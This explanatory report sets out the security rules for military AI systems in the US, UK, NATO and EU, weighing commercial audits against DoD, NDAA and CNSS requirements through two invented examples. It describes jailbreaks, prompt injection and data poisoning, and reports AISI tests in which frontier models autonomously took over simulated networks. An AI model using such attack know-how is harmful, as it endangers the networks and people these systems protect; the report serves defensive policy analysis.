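# Security requirements for AI systems in military use, and where commercial security practice falls short

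## What military AI systems are and what commercial security practice covers

Military AI systems are computer systems that use trained models for military work such as sorting intelligence, recognizing objects in camera images or planning supplies. Commercial companies built most of these models for civilian customers. Before such a system goes into service in the United States, the person or office responsible for it (the system owner) must show that its security is adequate, and an authorizing official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The supplier usually provides commercial audit reports and certificates, which contain some of the information the official needs for that decision but leave out much of it.

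### The model and what surrounds it

An AI system consists of a model and the infrastructure layer that runs it. The model is a large set of numbers, called model weights, which the developer obtained by training on data. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The infrastructure layer is everything else, including the servers or on-board computer, operating system, network connections and access controls. The US Department of Defense's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) makes the same division. The guide is mostly advice on how to apply rules that already bind the department. It compares the infrastructure layer to a security wrapper. The layer supplies the computing power, and administrators use it to watch for intrusions, respond to them and recover.

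The division matters because a test of one part can miss a fault in the other. A scanner for out-of-date software will not detect that a developer unknowingly trained a model on tampered data. DoD tells its teams to use special scanning tools for AI, but says that for now these do not replace the ordinary scanners on the infrastructure layer.

The rest of this report uses two invented systems as examples. The first is a summarizer, a commercial language model that an army headquarters runs on a Secret network, which is a closed network for information classified at the middle of the three US levels. Analysts load dozens of intelligence reports and get back a one-page summary. The second is a drone that carries an image-recognition model on a small computer. It photographs roads, labels the vehicles it finds, and loses radio contact with its base for long stretches of each flight. When contact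 returns, it sends its labels to people who choose targets. The drone is an edge device, meaning equipment that runs the model in the field, often with no network connection.

Security engineers and US law divide information security into three properties: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the information. The summarizer could breach it by producing a summary that lets the wrong reader work out who an informant is. Integrity means that nobody has altered the information without permission. An attacker could compromise the drone's integrity by changing the training data so that the model labels one type of missile launcher as a civilian truck, but labels everything else correctly and passes a casual check. Availability means that people who need the information can get it in time. The drone could lose availability through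 a routine license check, because if its software has to contact the supplier's server before it starts the model, the model will not start beyond radio range.

DoD treats confidentiality and integrity as the usual priorities for AI, but adds availability because people in operations need timely information. These aims can conflict. If the drone erases its model whenever it loses contact, an enemy who recovers the wreck can't get the model, but an enemy can put every drone out of action just by jamming the radio. The owner has to decide which risk to accept for the mission, and commercial certification doesn't settle that choice.

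### What the auditors examine

Civilian customers rely on independent auditors and rarely test a supplier's security themselves. They most often ask for a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, and now sometimes also ask AI companies for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

A SOC 2 report gives an accountant's opinion on a company's controls, using criteria published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The company describes its service and its controls, and chooses which of these areas to include, though security is compulsory. In a Type 1 report, the accountant judges the design of the controls on a single date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months. For example, the accountant might check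 a sample of departed employees to see whether the company closed their accounts on time.

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for information security management systems, the policies, responsibilities and routines an organization uses to find and deal with its security risks. The organization sets the scope, assesses its risks, and states which of the 93 controls in the standard's annex it applies and why it leaves out the others. A certification body audits the management system, does a shorter check each year, and repeats the full audit every three years. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same approach to AI. Auditors look for an AI policy, named responsibilities, assessments of risk and of the effects on people, and records of how the organization manages its data and tests its models.

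A military buyer should want all of this. A company that does not know who can log in to its servers cannot protect model weights either. But the auditors examine the organization. A SOC 2 report covers its controls, and audits under the two ISO standards cover its management system. None of the three sets a level of resistance that a model must reach under attack, and none requires the auditor to attack the model. If the company's own procedures call for attack tests, the auditor can check that staff ran them and followed up on the findings. An owner who wants to see the findings has to ask the company. FedRAMP, the US government's approval program for cloud services, and CMMC, the Defense Department's scheme for checking its contractors, also focus on services and companies.

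The threats that DoD lists for AI development environments include several that commercial security practice leaves out. Any competent audit would cover unauthorized access, but the list also includes evasion attacks, in which someone alters an input so that the model misreads it, and attacks that infer whether a particular record was in the training data. An attacker can mount both through the model's ordinary inputs, even when every account and firewall is working correctly.

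Government tests also show directly that models yield to attack. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in December 2025, summarizes two years of this testing. Every system tested remained vulnerable to some way of bypassing its safeguards. The time testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting past a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. That is real progress, but several hours is not long for a determined attacker. DSIT did not sort the results by certificate, so they cannot be used to judge the certificates themselves. However, because every system was vulnerable, a buyer could not have avoided the weakness by choosing a different one from that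 group.

A SOC 2 report on a supplier's public cloud service covers only that service. The summarizer runs on a Secret network, so much of the infrastructure that the accountants examined is not part of the deployed system. The report is still evidence of how the supplier built and stored the model. Probably no audit has ever covered the drone's on-board computer. A Type 2 report can also go out of date, because it describes a past period and an AI system, as DoD points out, may change while in operation, through new training data or a new model.

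### What changes in military use

Most civilian companies defend themselves chiefly against criminals, who tend to go elsewhere once an attack costs more than it earns. A state intelligence service can pay a team for years to reach one target. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports that Richard Horne, who heads the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), was to describe such attackers in a speech prepared for November 3, 2026. He was to say that Russia was making sustained attempts to penetrate UK military networks, and that China's activity was the most sophisticated and sustained cyber challenge the UK faces. Moscow and Beijing have repeatedly denied such accusations, and outsiders cannot check the intelligence behind them. DoD also names foreign intelligence collection and reverse engineering among the risks of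 buying technology, and requires its organizations to hold suppliers to the security standards they apply to themselves. A good SOC 2 report does not show that a supplier meets those standards.

Secrecy also works differently when the law enforces it. A company may accept a small risk of leaking customer data, and if the data leaks, it notifies the customers and pays. The US government marks information Secret when its unauthorized disclosure could be expected to cause serious damage to national security, and a person who discloses it can go to prison. These restrictions also make faults harder to fix, a problem commercial buyers seldom face. When a civilian customer's model malfunctions, the supplier's engineers can examine the inputs and logs to find the cause. On the Secret network, engineers without a clearance may not see either, so they can't find and fix faults in their usual way.

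The consequences of a mistake are also larger. A poor summary of a sales meeting wastes an afternoon, but a poor summary of intelligence reports can send a patrol down the wrong road or persuade a government that an attack is coming. If the drone's model labels a bus as a troop carrier, people may die. Commercial risk management works largely by putting a price on losses, and some of these losses have no sensible price. DoD asks teams to align their plans for testing AI models with its directive on autonomy in weapon systems, which has no counterpart in a SOC 2 audit.

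Military systems also have to work while an enemy interferes with them. Ordinary commercial security depends on a constant connection, which the supplier uses to send updates, revoke stolen passwords and collect logs for analysts to monitor centrally. Distance or jamming, which drowns radio signals in noise, can cut the drone off from all of this. An enemy who captures the aircraft can spend as long as they like taking its computer apart in a laboratory. Auditors who assess availability for a SOC 2 report look at measures such as backups, spare capacity and recovery plans, which do little for an aircraft in flight. DoD wants AI tested in conditions that represent contested operations, because supply-chain checks alone do not establish that a system will keep working in them.

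### The falling cost of an attack

Of these four differences, the state attacker's advantage in skill and money is changing fastest. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* quotes the NCSC's annual report for the year to August 2026, which describes AI as making attacks "easier, faster, and cheaper to execute". The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has measured part of this effect.

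AISI tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model attempts a complete attack. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network and requires 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take humans 20 hours. No model had finished it until April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview, from the US company Anthropic, did so in three of ten attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Soon afterwards, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. By June, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, was counting Mythos among the "cyber weapons"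 that companies were releasing, according to Stassis (2026) in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on December 1, covers tests on Zero Energy, a harder range whose builders tried to secure the network properly and planted no route through it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reported the costs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to take over the target, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168, about 60 percent less money. Both models succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in all of its runs.

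The $168 figure comes from a comparison of two models on one small network and covers only the cost of running the model, so it should not be read as the price of breaking into a military network. "The Last Ones" has no defenders, and the attacker starts with access. Zero Energy had automated protection but no people monitoring it, AISI had switched off one of the Windows security features, and a faulty router setting gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization. He also noted, in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

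AISI also ran the Zero Energy tests with the models' safeguards against cyber misuse disabled. An ordinary customer cannot disable them, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision. In 2025 such models trailed the leading ones by six to ten months. AISI has since found a narrower gap, but cautioned that this does not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in ability. Haigh put the lag at four to six months and expects open models with abilities like Astra's during 2027.

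The ranges are informative to different degrees for the two example systems. The summarizer runs on a closed Secret network, so the hard part of an attack is getting in, which "The Last Ones" does not simulate. But the supplier keeps the weights and training data on a corporate network in its offices, which is much closer to what AISI simulated. Cheaper attacks therefore threaten the supplier first, and a model altered there could later enter the Secret network with everyone's approval.

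### Where commercial practice is ahead

Even so, military networks are not necessarily safer places to run a model than commercial clouds. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised patching vulnerabilities within hours, not days, and large cloud companies are often better placed to do that than armed forces are. They run a few standard designs across very large numbers of machines, keep engineers on duty around the clock, and can use what they learn from an attack on one customer to protect the others. A military network often has older equipment, many separate owners and an approval step for each change. The US Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, reported in 2018 that in one test of a weapon system only one of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment had been fixed, though this is a single, fairly old case.

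DoD's own procedure also takes time, because the AI team has to retest the model after administrators repair a serious flaw in the infrastructure layer, in case the repair has harmed the model. If nobody can repair the flaw before deployment, the authorizing official may reject the system or approve it for use with the flaw on record and a plan to deal with it.

Most security incidents exploit ordinary weaknesses. According to ITPro, the NCSC found that 88 percent of incidents in large organizations began through an application open to the internet, a deceptive message, misuse of a valid account, or a remote-access service. SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 auditors spend much of their time on these weaknesses. A cloud company that runs a closed facility for government customers may well therefore protect the summarizer's infrastructure layer better than the headquarters could on its own servers. The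 drone loses that advantage when its radio link drops, because nobody can then send it a patch.

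## Finding which laws and policies apply

No single US law lists the security requirements for a military AI system. The system's owner has to put them together from rules for all federal computers, stricter rules for military and intelligence systems, Defense Department instructions, and AI-specific rules that were still incomplete in late 2026. According to the National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026), existing rules on cybersecurity, data rights, export controls and supply chains also apply to companies selling AI to the department, and such sales are not a separate kind of procurement.

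Statutes and presidential memoranda bind the department, and the department's instructions bind the armed services and defense agencies. A commercial supplier is bound mostly by its contract, so an owner who finds a requirement in an instruction also has to check that the supplier's contract includes it.

Since September 2025, the Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a second name (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). Recent documents therefore use "DoW" where older ones use "DoD".

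### The rules for every military system

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting the agency's information in proportion to the harm a breach could do. This duty extends to systems that a contractor runs on the agency's behalf. If a cloud company hosts the summarizer for the army, the army has to make sure the company protects it. But the act generally does not cover the supplier's own network, where the supplier trained the model for all its customers.

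The act treats national security systems separately. A system qualifies if its use involves intelligence, cryptology for national security or the command of military forces, if it is an integral part of a weapon, if it is critical to a military or intelligence mission, or if it handles classified information. Routine business software, such as payroll, does not count as critical to a mission. The summarizer qualifies on two grounds, because it works on intelligence reports and runs on a Secret network. The drone very probably qualifies too, since it supplies information to the people who choose targets. The summarizer's commercial language model would not qualify if a personnel office used it to draft payroll letters on an unclassified network, so an owner cannot tell from the model alone whether a system qualifies.

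President Trump replaced the top-level rules for national security systems on June 12, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) rescinded a directive from 1990 and a memorandum from 2022, and re-established the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets security rules for them across the government. Agencies must comply with the committee's directives. Where the committee has issued nothing, standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) apply as a minimum. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) can also issue emergency directives when a serious threat appears.

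The White House gave the committee 90 days to review all its existing policies and another 90 to withdraw or align those it identified, making the final deadline about December 9, 2026. An owner who began work on the summarizer that spring could be following a rule that the committee has since changed. The committee's secretariat must maintain a portal of current guidance, available on unclassified, Secret and Top Secret networks, and the owner should check it before relying on a saved copy.

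Two department instructions apply below this level. DoD Instruction 8500.01 is the general rule on cybersecurity. DoD Instruction 8510.01 establishes the Risk Management Framework, the procedure in which an owner chooses security controls, has assessors examine them, and asks for an authorization to operate. Under 8500.01, owners must categorize every system using CNSS document 1253. According to DoD's tailoring guide, since October 2023 they have also had to take their controls from it, whether or not the system is a national security system. The legal distinction therefore matters less inside the department than it would in a civilian agency, because the controls for the payroll assistant and the summarizer come from the same catalog. The distinction still affects who can give the owner orders, since the committee's directives and the NSA director's emergency directives apply only to national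 security systems.

The two instructions are only part of the department's cybersecurity policy. The CSIAC's *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025), from a Pentagon information center, lists 8500.01 alongside separate documents on incident handling, communications security, biometrics and workforce qualifications. The department is also changing the procedure. In September 2025 it announced a five-phase Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct built around automation and continuous monitoring, according to Friedman's *Pentagon launches new cyber risk management approach focused on speed, continuous monitoring* (2025). However, in July 2026 the Department of Defense's online library still offered instructions for fitting each type of purchase into the older Risk Management Framework.

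### What Congress and the White House ordered for AI

Most of the AI-specific laws and policies are orders to write further rules. Congress issued its orders in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the annual defense policy law, enacted on December 18, 2025. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires the department to write a security policy for the AI it uses, and the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires it to write security requirements for the companies that supply AI. The president issued more orders on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

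| Document | Ordered in | Due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security policy for the department's AI | Section 1512 | Mid-June 2026 | The department's own organizations |
| Status update on the supplier framework | Section 1513 | Mid-June 2026 | Congressional defense committees |
| Report on the department's AI security practices | Section 1512 | August 31, 2026 | House and Senate Armed Services Committees |
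| Governance policy for AI in national security systems | NSPM-11 | About September 3, 2026 | Agencies that run these systems |
| Baseline AI security practices | NSPM-11 | About October 3, 2026 | Four senior officials, for review before publication |
| Security framework for AI suppliers | Section 1513 | No date | Suppliers, through purchasing rules |

In section 1512, the U.S. Congress named seven threats that the policy must address: model tampering, data leakage, supply chain attacks, jailbreaks, prompt injection, model serialization attacks, and model extraction. In prompt injection, a language model obeys text in a document as if it were an instruction. A model serialization attack hides harmful code in the file that stores a model, and model extraction means copying a model by studying its answers to many queries.

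The list of seven threats suits the summarizer better than the drone. It includes jailbreaks and prompt injection, which mainly concern language models, but omits the evasion attacks that could make the drone mislabel a vehicle. It also does not name data poisoning, although Congress included that in section 1513. The Congressional Research Service lists data poisoning under section 1512, but the statute does not. The department may cover other threats, because Congress introduced the seven with the word "including". But an owner who treats the list as complete could approve the drone without considering evasion attacks, its most obvious weakness.

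Congress also told the department to adopt "industry-recognized frameworks" in the policy, and to set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI throughout its life. So Congress expects the department to build on commercial practice. The report due on August 31 should show how much of the department's security needs that practice can meet. For the report, the department had to assess its current practices, identify gaps in its defenses against AI-specific threats, analyze whether commercial tools could help close those gaps, and assess the risks of AI software that staff use without permission.

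Neither the policy nor the report appears to be public. The department may still have met its deadlines, because Congress required it to send the report to two committees but not to publish either document. An owner inside the department can ask the chief information officer's staff for the policy. A supplier that wants to know which tests its model must pass will have a harder time getting it.

### Stronger security for the most capable models

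Section 1513 matters more to suppliers. The U.S. Congress applied it to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI under an agreement with the department, and defined the technology broadly enough to include model weights, source code, training data and the software that tests a model. Its framework for suppliers must address insider threats, counterfeit parts, data poisoning, tampering and theft, as well as monitoring and incident reporting. In *CMMC for AI*, a commentary from the law firm Crowell & Moring, Ferraro calls the provision an "important first".

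Congress requires the department, as far as feasible, to draw on NIST's existing security publications and to build the framework as an extension of the department's own programs, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). This spares suppliers a second set of audits of the same security controls, such as firewalls. The drawback is that the department has to add requirements for AI models to a program it designed for another purpose.

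Protection must be proportional to the harm that would follow if someone stole or tampered with the technology. The strictest requirements are for the most capable AI, which skilled attackers most want, and must give protection "similar to" that of national security systems. This is a large step up from a SOC 2 report, but Congress did not say how similar, or similar to which system. National security systems range from an office computer on a classified network to part of a weapon, and their controls differ. The department has to say in the framework whether a supplier needs cleared staff and a closed network, or only stronger versions of the controls it already has.

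The ranking could also leave the drone with less protection than its use deserves. Its image model is small and probably not among the most capable AI systems the department buys, but an error in its labels could kill people. The department must also consider how much tampering would harm national security, so it can correct for this, though it would have to consider the model's job and not just its general ability.

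The U.S. Congress required the department to weigh the security benefits of new requirements against how much they would slow AI development and deployment. One good reason to do so is that soldiers who wait an extra year for the summarizer keep reading dozens of reports by hand and may miss something. Another is that if the requirements are too expensive to meet, some suppliers will sell only to civilians, which leaves the department with fewer and perhaps worse models. The argument on the other side is that officials under pressure will tend to favor speed, because delay is easy to see and measure, while a hidden flaw does no harm until an enemy uses it. Congress tried to limit this tendency by asking for a transparent analysis of the trade-offs.

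In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and to make the latest models available within 30 days of their public release. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, Courtney (2026) discusses this order alongside the security duties in the NDAA. Program managers must obey both. Thirty days is very little time to test a new model for hidden faults, let alone to repeat the tests after fixing one.

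The framework does not bind suppliers until the department changes its purchasing rules, which section 1513 also requires. Congress set no date for the framework or the rule change and asked only for a status update in mid-June 2026, which does not appear to be public. A separate team must produce a framework for assessing AI models, including their security, by June 2027, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). Another section already bans certain foreign AI.

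Two senators have proposed a bill, S. 5601, that would move faster on part of this by creating reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). It would cover companies that have or seek at least $100 million in AI contracts with the department, if they spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did. They would have to describe their security measures in every bid, recertify the information every 90 days, and report any acute risk to national security within 72 hours, according to *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (The Vanguard USA, 2026). The summarizer's owner would get more current information about the supplier than an annual audit provides. The drone's owner would probably not benefit, because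 a small company with its own image model would fall below both thresholds. The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee on September 29, 2026, and was still a proposal in October.

### The presidential memorandum

The White House organized its memorandum of June 5 under four headings: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Adoption means getting the newest models to users quickly. Adaptation means using commercial or open-source AI where it suits the mission, and building or customizing AI where it does not. Under assurance, agencies must test AI for security and make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no supplier can disable or change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Accountability makes commanders and agency heads answerable for respecting civil liberties. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment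 of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) predicts that the four headings will become contract requirements.

Most of the security content was left for later documents. The CNSS and the White House budget office had 90 days to issue a governance policy for AI in national security systems that was consistent, to the extent appropriate, with the rules for civilian agencies. The Secretary of Defense, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA had 120 days to write a joint risk strategy and guidance that sets baseline AI security practices, and to submit standard methods for testing AI.

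An owner can't assume that the documents will be public by their due dates. The baseline practices must pass a review by four senior officials before publication, and the White House also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum. After the governance policy comes out, each agency still has to update its own rules to match. For the summarizer, the safest course is to check the CNSS portal for the policy and record in the approval file which version, if any, was in force that day.

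The memorandum also rescinded the Biden administration's memorandum of October 2024 and its associated guidance. In December 2025, WilmerHale had noted that the framework for AI in national security issued under the earlier memorandum was still in place. The rescission took effect immediately, but the White House gave officials three months to write a governance policy. In the meantime, owners who had been working from the older framework had to fall back on the general cybersecurity rules.

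### What CMMC protects

Under CMMC, contractors must protect government information on their own networks. Level 1 covers routine contract information. Level 2 covers controlled unclassified information, which law or policy requires the holder to protect, such as a technical drawing of the drone's camera mount. A Level 2 company must meet 110 requirements from NIST. Level 3 adds protection against more skilled attackers.

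NIST wrote those 110 requirements to keep information confidential, and they cover little of what makes a delivered product sound. Suppose the drone's supplier stores the drawing of the camera mount on a well-protected network and trains the image model on photographs it bought from a civilian data company. A CMMC assessor would check how the supplier protects the drawing, but not whether the finished model starts up without a radio link. If the photographs contain no government information, nobody has to check them for false labels planted by an attacker.

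The department exempts contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf products from CMMC, so a company that sells the army an unmodified language model may never face an assessment. A CMMC certificate is useful evidence of how carefully a company handles government files. Some of the required controls, such as strong login checks, would also make the company's model weights harder to steal if it keeps them on the same network as those files. But a buyer cannot judge from the certificate, or from its absence, whether the model works as it should.

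The program came into dispute in 2026. Contractors had mostly assessed themselves since November 2025. The second phase, due to start on November 10, 2026, would have required outside assessments for many contracts. The Pentagon suspended that phase on July 13 and began a review meant to reduce the burden while preserving security, according to the Washington Examiner commentary *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

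Those who want a lighter program point to cost and delay. In its rulemaking, the department estimated that an outside Level 2 assessment would cost a small company more than $100,000, excluding the cost of the controls. A young AI company with one military customer may decide that keeping the customer is not worth the expense. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, discussed the program in August at an event titled "When the Math Doesn't Math". The event's stated aims included reducing "compliance friction", according to a photo caption in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026).

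Supporters of outside assessments can point to a 2019 report by the department's inspector general, which found that contractors were not consistently applying the required controls when the department relied on them to declare their own compliance. A company that overstates its security can be sued under the False Claims Act, but usually only after someone discovers the problem. Companies that had already paid for an assessment also lose much of the advantage they expected over competitors that had not.

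The case for outside checks seems stronger for a supplier that holds something a foreign intelligence service wants, such as a capable AI model, than for a small company that handles a few unimportant documents, where cost is a better objection. But even the full program would not have examined the model, so the AI owner would still lack information they need. The suspension also creates a problem for section 1513, in which Congress told the department to extend CMMC to AI security, because the department is now reconsidering CMMC itself.

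### How the tailoring guide became partly binding

With many documents unfinished or unpublished, the AI tailoring guide of July 2025 is still the most detailed public text for an owner. DoD describes it as "tailoring guidance and best practices" and lets each part of the department choose how to meet the binding rules. Stakeholders select the controls they judge appropriate and feasible from the guide's tables of recommended security controls. DoD did not apply the guide retroactively to systems already in operation, but it tells organizations to use it in their annual reviews.

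An owner who chooses from the tables must still follow the binding rules. DoD warns that tailoring does not permit skipping steps in the Risk Management Framework or accepting unmanageable risks. The owner records each departure in the system's security plan so the authorizing official can see it. If the official approves the system on condition that it meets a particular recommendation, the owner has to meet it. A contracting officer can also bind the supplier to a recommendation by copying it into the contract.

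The guide has two gaps that matter for the example systems. First, it doesn't explain how to apply zero trust to AI. Zero trust is a network design in which every request for data or software is checked, even if it comes from inside the network. Such guidance would be useful for the summarizer, which reads reports on behalf of many analysts with different permissions. Second, DoD chose not to cover differences between classification levels, except to refer owners of the most restricted intelligence systems to other policies, so the summarizer's owner will find no separate advice for a Secret network.

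A related case suggests that voluntary guidance gets uneven results. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported on how the Pentagon follows its six Responsible AI tenets, which it set out in a 2021 memo. Auditors surveyed officials on ten of more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Most had taken at least first steps toward following the tenets, but four said their project's requirements were not aligned with them, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and lack the force of a department instruction. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and the memo is a different document from the tailoring guide, but the guide has the same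 legal weakness.

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that Davies approved on August 31 and that took effect on September 8, has since made the guide's requirements a condition for one group of products. When parts of the department write proprietary software, they may use only AI services that suppliers "developed with AI cybersecurity requirements as defined in" the guide and that the department has formally authorized. The contract must guarantee that the supplier will not share government data or prompts, or use them to train outside models. Designated officials must also be able to audit and monitor how staff use the service.

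The condition is hard to apply because the guide leaves each owner to select the requirements. A company that sells a coding assistant cannot tell from the instruction which controls it needs, and two parts of the department could reach different answers about the same product. The wording also concerns how the supplier developed the service. Many commercial assistants were already on sale before July 2025, so their makers could not have followed the guide's present version. Perhaps the department will accept evidence that a product meets the recommendations now. It can also grant exceptions to the instruction.

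The summarizer does not fall under this condition, because analysts use it to read intelligence, not to write software. If army programmers use an AI assistant to write the page where analysts load their reports, the condition applies to the assistant. The programmers remain fully accountable for the code, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to a security-critical or safety-critical function. The programmers also may not paste non-public code into a public chatbot, because the Department of War limits such material to approved AI services on its own information systems.

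Other parts of the instruction apply more broadly. All software on the department's networks must come with machine-readable evidence of its components, how the developer built it, and its security. This requirement covers national security systems, so it applies to the software around the summarizer's model. For every "AI-enabled capability", teams must also set measurable performance goals, check them before deployment, and keep monitoring them in use. But the paragraph that calls for a record of models and datasets concerns AI that helped to write or test software. It does not clearly require such a record for the model inside the summarizer, so it is up to the owner to ask for one.

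### British, NATO and European Union rules

The British Ministry of Defence has one binding policy document for AI, while the Pentagon has many. Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936 covers "dependable" AI, and the ministry published its mandatory first part in November 2024. Security is one part of dependability, along with safety, law and ethics, and each defense organization must name a senior officer responsible for AI. A British owner of the summarizer would therefore find more of the policy in one place, but would still need the ministry's general security rules for the network.

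Under those general rules, the senior person responsible for a program now owns its cyber risk throughout the system's life. The ministry began introducing this approach, called Secure by Design, in 2023 to replace accreditation, in which a separate official signed off a system's security. The change should encourage teams to deal with security early, because they cannot leave problems for an accreditor to find. It also removes the independent official who could refuse approval, as a US authorizing official can, and a program leader with a delivery date to meet may judge the risk more leniently than an outsider would.

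For suppliers, the nearest British equivalent of CMMC is Defence Standard 05-138. The Ministry of Defence assesses the cyber risk of a contract and asks the supplier to meet one of four levels of control. Like CMMC, the standard covers the company and its systems. It does not specify how well a delivered model must resist poisoned training data or hostile inputs.

NATO leaves most of these matters to its members. Its AI strategy, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, contains six principles of responsible use, including reliability, traceability and governability. These principles are political commitments, and an owner needs more detailed national requirements to test a model against them. NATO's security policy for classified information has more force. If the summarizer processes NATO Secret reports, it needs security accreditation under that policy, whichever member state owns it.

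The European Union's AI Act contains some of the most specific civilian rules. It requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to take measures against data poisoning, hostile inputs and attacks on confidentiality, threats that ordinary commercial audits do not test for. But the act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Member states wanted to keep control of their own defense, and armed forces have needs that a civilian regulator may not understand. A European army buying the drone's model therefore cannot rely on the act to make the supplier protect it against poisoned data.

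Some protection remains because of the word "exclusively." A company that sells a general-purpose language model to civilian customers in the EU keeps its duties for that model even when an army also buys it. For the most powerful models, those duties include adequate cybersecurity for the model and the computers that hold it. The army should not assume that the civilian safeguards carry over to a version that the company retrains solely for military use.

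The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, has a similar exclusion. From December 2027, manufacturers will have to design products securely, deal with vulnerabilities and provide security updates for a stated period. The law excludes products developed or modified exclusively for national security or defense, and those designed specifically to process classified information. If the drone carries a commercial computer that farmers can also buy, the manufacturer must give the army the same updates it gives farmers, but if the manufacturer modifies the computer solely for the drone, the army has to require those updates in its contract.

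## Setting the level of protection and choosing where the system runs

Once the system's owner knows which rules apply, they rate how much harm a security failure would do. The rating determines which security controls the system starts with. It also limits where the system can run, because almost any computer may hold public documents but very few may hold Secret ones.

### Rating the harm

Under the federal standard FIPS 199, US agencies rate how much harm would follow if a system lost confidentiality, integrity or availability, giving each a separate rating. Low means a limited adverse effect on an organization's work or property, or on people. Moderate means a serious effect, and high means a severe or catastrophic one.

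The owner first lists every type of information the system handles. Whoever is responsible for each type, who may work in another organization, sets its ratings. For each property, the owner then gives the system the highest rating that any type received. If the summarizer handles intelligence reports with a high confidentiality rating and user accounts with a moderate one, the system's confidentiality rating is high.

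Under the FIPS 200 standard, civilian agencies then apply the highest of the three ratings to the whole system, which leaves only three possible results. CNSS, the committee that sets the rules for national security systems, rejected this step in *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), usually called CNSSI 1253. It keeps the three ratings separate, so there are 27 possible combinations (3 × 3 × 3), which owners write as a code such as M-M-H. It also states which of the three properties each control protects. The owner therefore starts with controls that fit the system's actual risks and has fewer to add or remove later.

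The summarizer probably rates high for confidentiality and integrity, since a leak could expose an informant and a false summary could endanger a patrol. Its availability rating could be moderate, since analysts can read the reports themselves. The drone's photographs of roads lose most of their value within hours, so its confidentiality rating could be moderate. The drone's integrity rating is high because a wrong label can get people killed, and its availability rating is high if commanders depend on it to find launchers before they fire. The people responsible for the information could reasonably choose other ratings.

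| System | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Result under CNSSI 1253 | Result under the civilian rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizer | High | High | Moderate | H-H-M | High |
| Drone | Moderate | High | High | M-H-H | High |

Under the civilian rule, both owners would start with the same controls, including some that CNSSI 1253 does not require for their systems. The summarizer's owner would have to pay for a second site that is ready to take over, which NIST expects for high-impact systems but not for moderate-impact ones. The drone's owner would have to apply the same confidentiality controls to photographs that are soon worthless as to the intelligence reports.

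The civilian rule is simpler, though, and its mistakes tend toward too much protection. With separate ratings, a single misjudgment matters more. If the drone's owner lists the photographs and labels but forgets the model, which is also information an enemy could recover from a wreck, the moderate confidentiality rating would be too low, and the high ratings for integrity and availability would not make up for it.

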